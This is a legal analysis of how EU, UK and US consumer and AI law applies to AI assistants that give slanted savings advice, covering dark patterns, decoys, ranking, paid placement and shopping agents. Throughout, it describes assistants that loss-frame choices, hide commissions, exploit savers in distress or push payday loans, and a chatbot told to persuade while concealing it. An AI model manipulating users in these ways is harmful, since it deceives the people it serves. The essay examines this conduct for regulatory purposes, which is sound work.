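A New York law signed in December 2025 and in effect since February 2026 lets the state's attorney general act against unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. Its definition of "abusive" follows the Dodd-Frank Act but is not limited to consumer finance, so it could cover an AI assistant that exploits a customer's trust to sell a fitness tracker, a sale outside the CFPB's authority.

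Some states have also passed laws specifically about AI systems that talk to people:

- *Utah* does not allow a business to defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement. Under a 2025 law, a mental health chatbot may not promote a product in conversation unless it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship.
- *Maine* requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice.
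- *California* has banned AI systems since January 2026 from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. Another California law requires companion chatbots, which people use for social contact, to disclose that they are AI if users might be misled.

These laws mostly address whether the user knows the advisor is an AI. That knowledge may do little to counter slanted framing, since labelling text as AI-generated made no difference to how persuasive it was in the UK experiment on policy opinions. Utah's rule on sponsorship is closer to what the saver needs, but it applies only to mental health chatbots.

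States have also begun to sue over what chatbots write. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies under the state's consumer protection act, among other laws, but the case concerns alleged harm to children, not slanted advice about what to buy.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output.

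An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court finds that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. General consumer protection acts are harder to attack as AI regulation because they apply equally to human salespeople.

Under the order's theory, a state that makes a model change a truthful answer is forcing it to deceive people. That argument would be hard to use against a rule requiring the saver's assistant to mention B's possible loss, because mentioning it makes the answer less deceptive, and the purpose of Section 5 is to prevent deception.

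## Do the bans on dark patterns and manipulative AI cover text a model writes?

The bans probably cover text a model writes. EU law defines an interface broadly enough to include a chatbot's sentences, and the EU's ban on manipulative AI does not mention interfaces. But each ban has another limit that matters more, so this coverage helps the saver less than it might seem to.

| Text | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
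|---|---|---|
| Article 25 of the EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Interfaces of online platforms | In force |
| Article 16e of the EU Consumer Rights Directive | Interfaces for selling financial services at a distance | Applies through national laws since 19 June 2026 |
| California's privacy law | Interfaces for obtaining consent to use personal data | In force |
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the EU AI Act | AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities and causes significant harm | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
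| Texas's AI law | AI that intentionally encourages self-harm, violence or crime | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Article 10 of the DFA proposal | Interfaces of every trader | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

The UK has no general ban of either kind and relies on the DMCC Act.

### Is a sentence part of an interface?

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks used on websites. Amazon's blue link described declining Prime as giving up fast, free delivery, and combined that wording with colour, size and position. An AI advisor can do this with wording alone, for example by writing that "choosing A means giving up a likely 600".

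The DSA, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, defines an online interface as "any software, including a website or a part thereof", and also covers apps. On a narrow reading, the interface is the chat window with its text box and buttons, and the model's answers are content shown inside it. The DSA's preamble gives this reading some support by placing dark patterns in an interface's "structure, design or functionalities".

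On a wider reading, a chatbot's answers are part of its interface because its software writes them. Article 25 covers how a company operates its interface as well as how it designs it. The article's examples of practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines include repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. Companies typically do this with pop-ups, but a chatbot can do it in its answers.

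The Commission's first fine under the DSA also supports the wider reading. In December 2025 it fined the social network X partly over the blue tick, which anyone could buy but led users to think that X had verified the account holder. The tick deceived users through its meaning rather than its size or position. X challenged the decision in court.

The wider reading seems better for text that the operator's own model writes. It does not make every post on a social network part of the interface, because users write those posts. It works less well for an isolated sentence, because a company designs, organises and operates a whole service, and one odd reply among a million is weak evidence of how it does so. If the company uses a system prompt to instruct the assistant to stress what savers give up by choosing A, that is a design decision on either reading.

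### Article 25 and the chatbots it misses

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An online platform is a service that stores information for its users and makes it public at their request, such as a social network or a marketplace. Small companies are exempt.

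A chatbot that answers one person in private spreads nothing to the public, so most AI assistants fall outside Article 25. The DSA has no category for chatbots. In late 2026 it can apply to them in two ways:

- *As part of a platform.* In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over the risks of building its chatbot Grok into the network.
- *As a search engine.* OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. The Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" from 45 million. Designation brings duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not bring Article 25, which binds only platforms.

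Article 25 may not apply even to a platform's assistant, because it excludes practices "covered by" the UCPD or EU data protection law. If "covered" means that a practice falls within the UCPD's scope, Article 25 applies to almost no selling, because nearly all selling to consumers is within that scope. If it means that the UCPD prohibits the practice, Article 25 could apply to slanted wording that the UCPD allows. The first meaning fits the text more naturally, and on that reading the UCPD, rather than Article 25, governs both of the saver's frames.

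An assistant with no stake in B may fall under neither law. The UCPD may not apply to its answers, because it is promoting nobody's product. That would remove the carve-out from Article 25, but Article 25 applies only if the assistant is part of a platform.

### Contracts for financial products

Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive uses the DSA's definition of an interface and most of the wording of DSA Article 25. It covers traders that conclude contracts at a distance for financial services, including banking, credit, insurance and investments, whether or not those traders are platforms. It applies "without prejudice" to the UCPD, so a court can apply both.

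The bank that runs the saver's assistant is such a trader if the saver can open A or buy B through the chat. Text that mentions "an 80% chance of a gain" but not the loss probably deceives the saver and so breaches Article 16e as well as the UCPD. Text that mentions only "a 1 in 5 chance of losing 1,000" could also impair an informed decision, although a bank that wants to sell B has little reason to leave out the gain.

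The sentence about giving up a likely 600, written after all the figures, is a harder case. The bank would argue that manipulation must mean more than choosing a persuasive true sentence. It could cite *Compass Banca*, in which the CJEU refused to treat a framing bias as undue influence without pressure. But the court was interpreting the UCPD's definition of an aggressive practice. The test under Article 16e is whether the interface materially distorts or impairs the consumer's ability to decide freely and with the right information, and it requires neither pressure nor a breach of professional diligence. That makes Article 16e the most promising EU rule now in force against this sentence, though it is new and untested.

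The article may not cover a comparison assistant that never concludes a contract, even if the saver goes straight from its answer to the bank's order form. Because the article is part of a directive, it binds traders only through national legislation. Each member state must address at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence, repeating a request after the consumer has chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. States may go further. A saver who keeps hearing about B after choosing A may therefore have a specific national rule to rely on in some countries but only the general wording in others.

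### California's definition

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", and several other states use nearly the same words. Under California's regulations, businesses must avoid confusing language as well as confusing buttons, so the definition clearly covers wording. A company's intention is relevant but not decisive. A company that learns of the effect and leaves its interface unchanged can be responsible even if it didn't intend the effect.

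In how it treats effects and intention, this is as generous to the consumer as anything in EU law, but its purpose is much narrower. It is used to decide whether a business has valid consent to use someone's personal data and whether people can easily exercise their privacy rights. Neither of the saver's frames is about personal data, so neither is a dark pattern for this purpose.

A message the same assistant sends earlier in the conversation could still meet the definition. Suppose it asks for the saver's bank history by writing, "Without your transactions I can't protect you from losing money." This message seeks consent by emphasizing a possible loss. If it substantially impairs the saver's choice, the bank has no valid consent to use the transaction data, which it would need to identify the savers who fear losses most.

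### The ban on manipulative AI, element by element

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to AI systems whatever their interface, and a chatbot's sentences are plainly the output of an AI system. Point (a) bans supplying or using an AI system when five elements are all present. The table applies these elements to the sentence "choosing A means giving up a likely 600", again with all the figures on the screen.

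| Element | What the law requires | The saver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Arguable, if the operator chose the sentence to exploit fear of loss |
| Objective or effect | Either the aim or the result of distorting behaviour | Met if savers switch because of the sentence |
| Material distortion | A substantial change in behaviour | Depends on how many savers switch, and how readily |
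| Impaired decision | The person is appreciably less able to decide in an informed way, and decides differently as a result | Doubtful, because the saver has the figures |
| Significant harm | Harm that occurs or is reasonably likely | Probably absent |

"An 80% chance of a gain" fits the first four elements better, because leaving out the loss can be deceptive and makes an informed decision harder. The fifth element is still hard to meet, for the same reason.

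The word "purposefully" seems to clash with "objective or effect". If the technique must be purposeful, a slant a model picked up in training might escape the ban even when its effects are severe. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices focus on what a technique objectively aims to do. They accept that a system can learn manipulation from its training data, or from feedback that rewards it, without anyone intending it. On this view, a sycophantic habit could count as purposeful. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a company could reasonably argue that they leave the word "purposefully" with no effect.

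The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion may appeal to emotion, but it is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to decide. Manipulation works covertly and exploits biases or weaknesses in ways that undermine a person's autonomy. An assistant that writes "B earns more on average, you could lose 1,000, and we earn commission if you choose it" is persuading. If the assistant hides the commission and picks a reference point because cautious savers react to it, it moves towards manipulation, even though every figure is correct. The preamble to the AI Act adds that common and legitimate commercial practices which comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

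The last element, harm, matters most. The guidelines count financial loss, financial exclusion and economic instability as harm, and their examples include a chatbot that sells fraudulent products. They set no threshold in euros. A court would consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts.

For a saver with other money, moving from A to B is an ordinary investment risk. For someone who needs the full 10,000 for a house deposit, losing the house may be a significant harm, though an enforcer would still have to argue that a 20% chance makes it "reasonably likely". Point (a) also covers harm to a group, so an enforcer could try to add up small losses across thousands of customers. The law is unsettled on how far many small losses can amount to one significant harm.

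The e-book trial shows how much the significant-harm threshold excludes. One chatbot was instructed to persuade readers and to hide that it was doing so. The concealment looks like a manipulative technique, and the instruction is good evidence of an objective, but a reader who ends up with an unsuitable $8 novel has not suffered significant harm.

### Exploiting a person's situation

Point (b) of the AI Act's ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like point (a), it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a particular technique or separate proof that the person was less able to make an informed decision. Point (b) is therefore easier to apply to true statements than point (a).

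The saver who wrote "I was made redundant last month and this is all I have" could qualify. Under the guidelines, unemployment and heavy debt can count as economic situations even if they are temporary. Troubles that can happen to anyone, such as loneliness, do not qualify by themselves. A recently bereaved saver would therefore have a better claim under the DMCC Act, since the CMA counts mourning as a circumstance that makes people vulnerable.

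Recommending B to a saver who has been made redundant is unlawful only if the assistant exploits that situation, for instance by writing "At 4% your savings won't last" because it has worked out that the saver is frightened of running out of money. A loss of 1,000 is also more serious when the saver has no salary to replace it.

A case about loans would often be easier to make. The guidelines describe targeting people in financial difficulty with predatory financial products as a typical breach of point (b), and the open-weight models did something similar when they promoted payday loans to simulated users in distress. An enforcer would still need evidence that real borrowers took loans they would otherwise have refused, which a simulation cannot provide.

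### Texas and intention

An early Texas bill, introduced in December 2024, copied much of the EU's Article 5(1)(a), including its reference to the "objective or effect" of distorting behaviour. The legislature dropped that approach and in 2025 passed a ban on developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

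Both of the saver's frames fall well outside this ban. Buying B is legal and physically harms nobody, so a bank in Texas could instruct its assistant to frighten savers out of A without breaking the AI law. The state's ordinary law on deceptive trade practices would still apply.

Intent also matters for harms the Texan ban covers. A model that encourages self-harm because training made it too agreeable may not breach the ban, since nobody intended that result. Under the AI Act, the effect can be enough without intent. The Texan law gives developers more certainty, because they usually know what they intend but may not know what their models have learned. It also gives them less reason to investigate their models' behaviour.

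### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission writes in its explanatory memorandum to the DFA proposal that one directly applicable regulation would replace 27 national versions of the UCPD and keep its general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its existing blacklist. The memorandum relies on a review covering 2017 to 2023, which found that EU consumer law was still useful but that it was unclear how it applied to newer digital practices. The law firm Heuking (2026) notes that the EU's recent digital legislation had left general consumer law largely unchanged.

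Enforcement is probably the more important reason, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The Commission wants to pursue some large cross-border infringements itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

Article 10(1) would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The wording comes from Article 25 of the DSA, so a court would probably also follow the DSA on what counts as an interface. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface and has no exception for practices covered by consumer law.

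The proposal would change what an enforcer has to prove in the saver's case. The best way to challenge "choosing A means giving up a likely 600" under the UCPD is the general clause, which requires both a breach of professional diligence and a material distortion. Under Article 10, distortion would be enough. The proposal would also make any breach of its digital fairness rules automatically unfair. A bank could no longer defend the sentence by showing that every competitor's assistant writes the same thing. It could still argue that the sentence doesn't change an average saver's decision, or that a sentence is not an interface. The second argument matters little today but would matter a good deal under the proposal.

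Article 16e would disappear, because the Commission considers that Article 10 covers the same conduct. But Article 16e protects the consumer's ability to make a free and informed decision, while the last part of Article 10 protects economic behaviour. If the assistant confused a saver who would have chosen B anyway, the saver may have a better argument under Article 16e.

The proposal offers less protection to people who use an assistant with no stake in B. According to the memorandum, the proposal's rules on dark patterns apply only to commercial practices towards consumers, so the doubt about such assistants under the UCPD would remain. In May 2026 the DSA Observatory, a research project on platform regulation, had called for a wider definition covering every influence and interaction consumers encounter online.

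*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. This change might narrow the gap. If a subscription chatbot flatters the saver's plan to buy B so that the saver keeps chatting, the relevant decision could be to stay with the chatbot, whatever happens to the 10,000.

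### Dark patterns that need no screen

Article 10 comes with a blacklist of deceptive designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, so an enforcer would not have to prove any effect on consumers. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) counted ten such designs two days before publication. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The European Commission's list also includes false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. Most of these designs have an equivalent in conversation.

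| Pattern | On a screen | In the saver's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts to reverse a decision | A pop-up returns after the user closes it | "Before I open A, shall we look at B once more?", for the third time |
| Complicated refusal | The "decline" link leads through several pages | Each "no" to B leads to another question |
| False low stock | "Only five left" | "B closes to new savers tonight", when it does not |
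| Fake notification | An alert with nothing behind it | "There's an urgent update on your savings", followed by a pitch for B |
| Ticked extras | A box the user has to clear | "I've added B to your order, tell me if you'd rather not" |

Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave "Only five left" as her example at the launch. It is also the easiest example to apply to a chat, because a false statement is still false there. The UCPD's blacklist already bans falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time.

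Two other familiar patterns are closer to pure framing, and an assistant can use both with words alone. The first is presenting refusal as the wrong choice, as Amazon's blue link did. A button shown to a saver might read "No thanks, I'm happy to earn less", and an assistant could write a milder version, "choosing A means giving up a likely 600". The second is suggesting that the highlighted option is the only one. An assistant might describe B and ask, "Shall I open it for you?", without mentioning A. A web page usually still shows the rival option somewhere, perhaps in grey, but a chat shows only the options the assistant mentions.

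An automatic ban on presenting refusal as the wrong choice would also catch some good advice, because refusal sometimes is the wrong choice. If an employee is about to decline an employer's offer to match pension contributions, a good advisor will explain what declining would cost, and the natural way to do so is to frame it as a loss. A button labelled "No, I don't want free money" can't be justified in this way, because it only needs to record a decision. A court applying such a ban to a chat would need to tell advice from pressure, perhaps by asking whether the statement is true for this person and whose interest it serves. The court would then be making much the same assessment that a blacklist is supposed to avoid.

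In February, the campaign group EDRi (2026) had asked for a blacklist entry on "emotionally manipulative framing designed to pressure or distort decision-making". That wording would describe the saver's problem directly, but "designed to" would again raise the question of intention, and "distort" the question of effect.

The Commission could also add patterns later by delegated act, which lets it amend parts of a law without a full legislative process. It could add a conversational pattern this way once there is better evidence of what chatbots do. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far this power can go, because the EU treaties allow only Parliament and the Council to decide a law's essential elements. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

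### Reactions and timetable

The law professor Christoph Busch gives the most positive assessment, calling the proposal the largest reform of EU consumer law in twenty years. In comments collected by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, he says it fits well with existing legislation and fills gaps in the DSA and the AI Act, including on AI agents that shop for people. But Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when they use such agents.

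Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, welcomes the blacklist. Existing law often prohibits the same tricks, but she argues that making regulators prove unfairness case by case has not stopped the tricks from spreading. She objects that the rest of the proposal leaves people to protect themselves, mainly by turning off addictive features. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (roughly, "five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a slacker of a law"), the journalist Meineck (2026) counts Article 10 among the proposal's ambitious parts and says its value depends on enforcement. He complains that advertisers could still target adults by wealth or self-esteem.

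That complaint matters for an assistant that adapts its wording to each saver. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits that ban. The proposal does widen the UCPD's definition of a vulnerable consumer to include a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The redundant saver is more likely to count as vulnerable under this wording than under the UCPD's list of infirmity, age and credulity. The wording is still narrower than the DMCC Act's, which refers to a person's circumstances without requiring them to be grave. Some members of the European Parliament doubt the distinction between vulnerable consumers and others. Stroebele Romero quotes the Danish social democrat Christel Schaldemose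 as saying that most people can be deceived online and everyone is at risk.

The proposal's relationship with the DSA also needs clarifying. Busch and colleagues note that the proposal gives way to the DSA where the two overlap. But Article 25 of the DSA gives way to the UCPD, and under the proposal, references to the UCPD would become references to the new regulation. For a platform's chatbot, each law could therefore defer to the other. A court would probably resolve this by holding that Article 25 never applied to commercial practices, so the two don't overlap, but it would be simpler for the legislators to say so.

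Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, which is a short time to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which the regulation would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

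## Is a list of options unlawful if every statement in it is true?

A list of true statements can be unlawful, most clearly when the operator does not disclose that someone paid for a place on it. EU law bans undisclosed paid placement in search results outright, so an enforcer does not have to show that it changed anyone's decision. Decoys are much harder to challenge. The blacklists now in force in the EU and the UK do not include them, their effect is often small, and a saver with accurate figures for every option has no false belief about any of them. Whether the order of a list or the omission of options is unlawful depends mostly on what the operator claims the list is.

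### Do decoys work outside the laboratory?

In 1982, Huber and colleagues raised a product's share by about 9 points by adding a decoy. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) looked for the same effect in settings closer to real shopping. When people tasted a drink, or judged a hotel room from a photo instead of a score, the effect usually disappeared. They suggest that decoys may work only when every attribute is described by a number, as with a toaster oven that has a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5, and they question whether the effect matters in practice. The same year, Yang and Lynn reliably found the effect in only 11 of 91 attempts.

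Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that a decoy should not be expected to work when buyers care more about something else or are unlikely to notice that one option beats another. Simonson maintains that the effect often appears where price is one of the attributes, both in well-designed studies and in reality. Huber, Payne and Puto also replied, listing conditions that a fair test should meet. Trendl and colleagues (2021) then met those conditions using real films and found no effect.

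Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner (2020) studied sales at an online diamond retailer. They estimated that shoppers noticed only 11–25% of the time that one diamond was plainly better than another, but when they did notice, the better diamond sold about two to three times as fast. They also estimated that the plainly worse diamonds, acting as decoys, raised the retailer's gross profit by 14.3%.

Savings products are more like diamonds than hotel rooms, because people compare them by numbers. Decoys have worked best in formats close to a table of rates, odds and fees, so their failures with photos and films are little reassurance. The effect may still be small. If adding C caused the 2-percentage-point average shift that Huber and colleagues found for lotteries, it would move about 20 savers in 1,000 to B.

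### Decoys aimed at the model

An AI advisor often reads a list of products before writing its own, so a fund manager could add C to its catalogue to influence the model instead of the saver.

It is unclear whether that would work. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an experiment by Itzhak and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions showed the decoy effect. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports the opposite result from a newer test of Jev, a model that picks one option from a list. The researchers fixed their predictions in advance, gave Jev tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions into categories, and added one more category to the list. The extra option changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of cases, or 15% when it was a near-copy of an existing one. In close cases, the figures were 14–16% and 31%.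 But an option similar to the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability, whereas a decoy effect would have raised it.

The test shows that an extra option can change a model's choice. It is weaker evidence about product C, which is a worse product, because the option added in the test was a similar category. The model was the one choosing in both experiments, so neither shows how often a model adds decoys to the lists it writes for people.

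Consumer law is poorly suited to decoys aimed at a model. The tests in the UCPD and the DMCC Act concern a practice's effect on an average consumer, but here the fund manager has influenced software. An enforcer would have to trace the decoy's effect first on the model's answer and then on the saver's decision.

### Is option C misleading?

Suppose the assistant shows the saver all three products, with C beside B and every figure correct. To use the UCPD's ban on misleading actions, an enforcer would have to identify something the average saver wrongly believes. The saver knows that C costs more than B and pays less. Seeing C may make the saver like B more, but it does not give the saver a false belief. The ban on misleading omissions would not help the enforcer either, because the assistant has left nothing out about the products.

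The introduction to a list can be false even if every statement in the list is true. For example, "Here are three options that could suit you" is false because C suits nobody who can buy B, whereas "Here are our three products" is true. If the false introduction is likely to affect what the saver chooses, it could be misleading under the UCPD, the DMCC Act and Section 5.

C must also really be on sale. The EU and UK blacklists both ban offering a product at a stated price and then refusing to take orders for it, intending to promote a different one. A bank that invented C to make B look better would risk breaking that rule, though few savers would try to order C. C may also exist for an innocent reason, since fund managers often sell the same fund in several versions with different fees.

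A decoy works only if people notice that it is worse. An assistant that writes "C is B with higher fees, so there's no reason to choose it" is giving good advice, but it is also making the decoy as strong as possible. If the assistant instead describes B by its expected gain of 6% and C by the 9% it earns in a good year, C looks better than B. C then no longer works as a decoy, but some savers may buy it and end up 100 worse off than with B. The second list is much easier to challenge legally because it gives a false impression of which fund is better, so the law is more lenient towards the first list, even though it is the more effective decoy.

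Under the UCPD, only the general clause remains. An enforcer would have to show that including C fell short of honest practice and was likely to change an average saver's decision. Internal tests comparing sales of B with and without C would be the best evidence of both. But if C changes the decision of only 20 savers in 1,000, a court is unlikely to find that the average saver would have chosen differently without it. The same difficulty arises in the UK, because the DMCC Act also requires a likely change of decision.

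The list is no easier to challenge under Section 5. It is not deceptive unless it contains a misleading claim or omission. An unfairness claim faces the same obstacles as one against slanted wording, because savers who move to B earn more on average and could have chosen A.

A 2022 CMA discussion paper on online choice architecture lists decoys and choice overload among the practices that can harm consumers, but a discussion paper does not ban anything. The Czech journalist Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the DFA proposal's blacklist has 62 entries, but none of the dark patterns he names from it is a decoy. To challenge a decoy under the proposal, an enforcer would probably have to use the general ban in Article 10 and prove that the decoy was likely to distort consumers' behaviour.

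### Who comes first

In the e-book trial, listing sponsored books first in the chat had little effect on readers. Order can matter more when a model does the choosing, but the direction varies. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites a benchmark in which Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini models chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested four models, each choosing among three products in 800 trials. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points, although the smallest effect was not statistically significant. Having the highest rating raised it by 74 to 91 points. Newer models have replaced all of these, but an operator should still check whether shuffling its catalogue changes the assistant's advice.

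EU law requires some traders to explain how they rank options, though it does not prescribe an order. Article 7(4a) of the UCPD, added in 2019, applies to traders that let consumers search for products from different sellers by typing "a keyword, phrase or other input". They must publish the main parameters that determine the ranking, and the relative importance of each. Omitting this information is misleading if the omission is likely to change a consumer's decision.

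The question "Where should I put €10,000 for a year?" counts as a phrase under Article 7(4a), so an assistant that answers it by comparing several banks' products is probably covered, but a bank's assistant that presents only the bank's own products is not. The article also exempts general search engines, which have a similar duty under a separate EU regulation on platforms. The UCPD defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses. Describing product B in a warm paragraph and product A in a dull sentence could therefore count as ranking, even if A comes first.

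This duty is hard for an operator to meet with a language model, because the model does not rank options by a formula with weights that the operator could publish. The order can also change when the saver rephrases the question. The operator can still disclose what it controls, such as which catalogue the assistant searches, which preferences the system prompt sets, and whether commission affects the order. The law requires only a general description, so the operator does not have to explain each answer.

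The DMCC Act has no matching provision, but the CMA can treat unexplained ranking as a misleading omission. In 2019, six hotel-booking sites, including Booking.com and Expedia, committed to the CMA to make clear when commission had affected the order of results. US law imposes no general duty to explain a ranking, but the FTC can act if the operator describes the ranking falsely, as it did against the loan-comparison site LendEDU.

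### The option that is not there

Suppose another bank offers a product, D, that guarantees 4.5%, and the assistant never mentions it. D would leave the saver with 10,450, which is 50 more than A at no extra risk.

A bank normally has no duty to advertise its rivals. An average saver who asks a bank's own assistant about savings knows that other banks exist, so leaving out D is lawful unless the assistant implies that it has compared other banks' products. The assistant can call A "our best guaranteed rate", but not "the best guaranteed rate you can get", which is false.

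Comparison services differ because customers use them to find options they would otherwise miss. The CMA expects them to disclose how much of the market their AI agents have searched. In the US, a company needs a reasonable basis before it claims to have found "the best rate". A general assistant's training data may not include D, but under the UCPD that would not excuse a claim to have searched the whole market.

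The assistant could also leave out A. The saver would then see only B and C, and B is better than C on every count. If the bank sells A and the saver has asked for somewhere safe to keep a house deposit, the saver surely needs to know that A exists. Leaving it out would probably be misleading under the UCPD and the DMCC Act, even though the assistant described B and C accurately. The FTC would also have a good argument, because an answer to a request for safe products implies that it includes the safe product the bank sells.

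### Paid places

Point 11a of the UCPD's blacklist bans showing search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. The ban also applies to general search engines.

The payment can be indirect. The preamble to the 2019 directive that introduced the rule gives the example of a higher commission that specifically leads to a higher ranking. Ordinary listing fees do not count unless the seller pays them for a better position. If the operator uses the system prompt to make the assistant favour B because of a commission, the operator must disclose the payment. If the commission is the same for every product and the model has no information about it, the rule probably does not apply.

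If an assistant names only one product, its operator could argue that a ranking needs at least two products, or that a conversational answer is not a search result. The first argument is weak, because a product that appears alone has all the prominence, and point 11a also covers "any paid advertisement". The second is more serious because no court has settled it, but a saver who asks an assistant for a product and receives one has done much the same thing as someone who types the question into a search box.

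The UK blacklist bans paid editorial content that does not make the payment clear, which might cover a paid answer that reads like independent advice. The blacklist has no entry on search results, so if that ban does not apply, an enforcer has to show that hiding the payment was likely to change a consumer's decision.

In the US, the FTC's endorsement guides explain how Section 5 applies to paid recommendations. An endorsement is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. If the endorser has a connection with the seller that consumers would not expect and that would affect how much they trust the endorsement, the connection must be clearly disclosed. This description fits a general assistant that earns a commission on B well, but it fits a bank's own assistant less well, because customers expect a bank to promote its own products.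 In 2013, FTC staff also told search engine companies by letter that paid results need clear labels and that a voice interface should disclose them aloud.

The table applies these rules to an answer that recommends only B.

| Arrangement | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's manager pays for the mention, with no disclosure | Probably banned outright | Probably a misleading omission | Probably deceptive |
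| B pays extra commission and the prompt favours it, with no disclosure | Probably banned outright | Probably a misleading omission | Probably deceptive |
| All products pay the same commission and the model has no information about it | Point 11a probably does not apply | The CMA expects disclosure of links with suppliers | Disclosure needed if savers would not expect the commission and it matters to them |
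| A clearly labelled ad for B appears below an independent answer | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

The last row is closest to how large AI companies say they advertise. When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answer and not let them influence it. If a sponsor had paid to influence the answer itself, a label on a box below it would not be enough, and the disclosure would have to accompany the recommendation. Even this disclosure might satisfy the law without protecting many people, since labels made little difference to readers' choices in the e-book trial.

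### When the assistant can buy

An assistant that can place orders may never show the consumer a list. Articles 26 and 27 of the DFA proposal would introduce specific EU rules for such assistants. According to lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the proposal defines an automated system as software that can take actions and decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Dolejš adds that the definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI. It could therefore cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, and it applies to a system even if the user approves every purchase.

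An assistant that only recommends products is outside the definition. Article 26 also does not cover financial services, so it would not protect the saver even if the assistant bought B. It would apply if the saver asked a shopping agent to buy a fitness tracker.

The company offering the agent would have to make the consumer choose a level of autonomy at first use, and let them change it at any time. The table shows what each level would mean for an €80 tracker.

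| Level | Provider has no interest in the sale | Provider earns commission on the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | The agent asks first | The agent discloses the commission and asks first |
| Confirm only contracts over €100 | The agent buys the tracker | The agent discloses the commission and asks first |
| Confirm nothing | The agent buys the tracker | The agent discloses the commission and asks first |

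The last column comes from Article 26(4)(b). If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has any conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose it and obtain confirmation, whatever level the consumer has chosen. The William Fry lawyers describe this as a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". They point out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commission would have to ask for confirmation each time it proposed a contract that earned commission.

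Before asking for confirmation, the agent must give the main facts about the contract, including the price and the merchant's identity. Consumers keep their ordinary rights even if they let the agent buy without asking. Article 27 relaxes some information duties when both buyer and seller use automated systems.

According to Dolejš, Christoph Busch calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal and says the duty to disclose should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". Busch had himself argued for such rules, and the Commission's impact assessment cites his work. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) describes a paper in which he urged the EU to cover AI agents explicitly in the act.

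The rule on commissions seems stronger than a label alone because the purchase cannot go ahead until the consumer responds. But someone who has asked an agent to save them time may approve whatever it proposes. The rule also applies only when there is a payment or a conflict of interest, so an agent that favours one brand because of its training, or because it was influenced by a seller's decoy, could still buy without asking.

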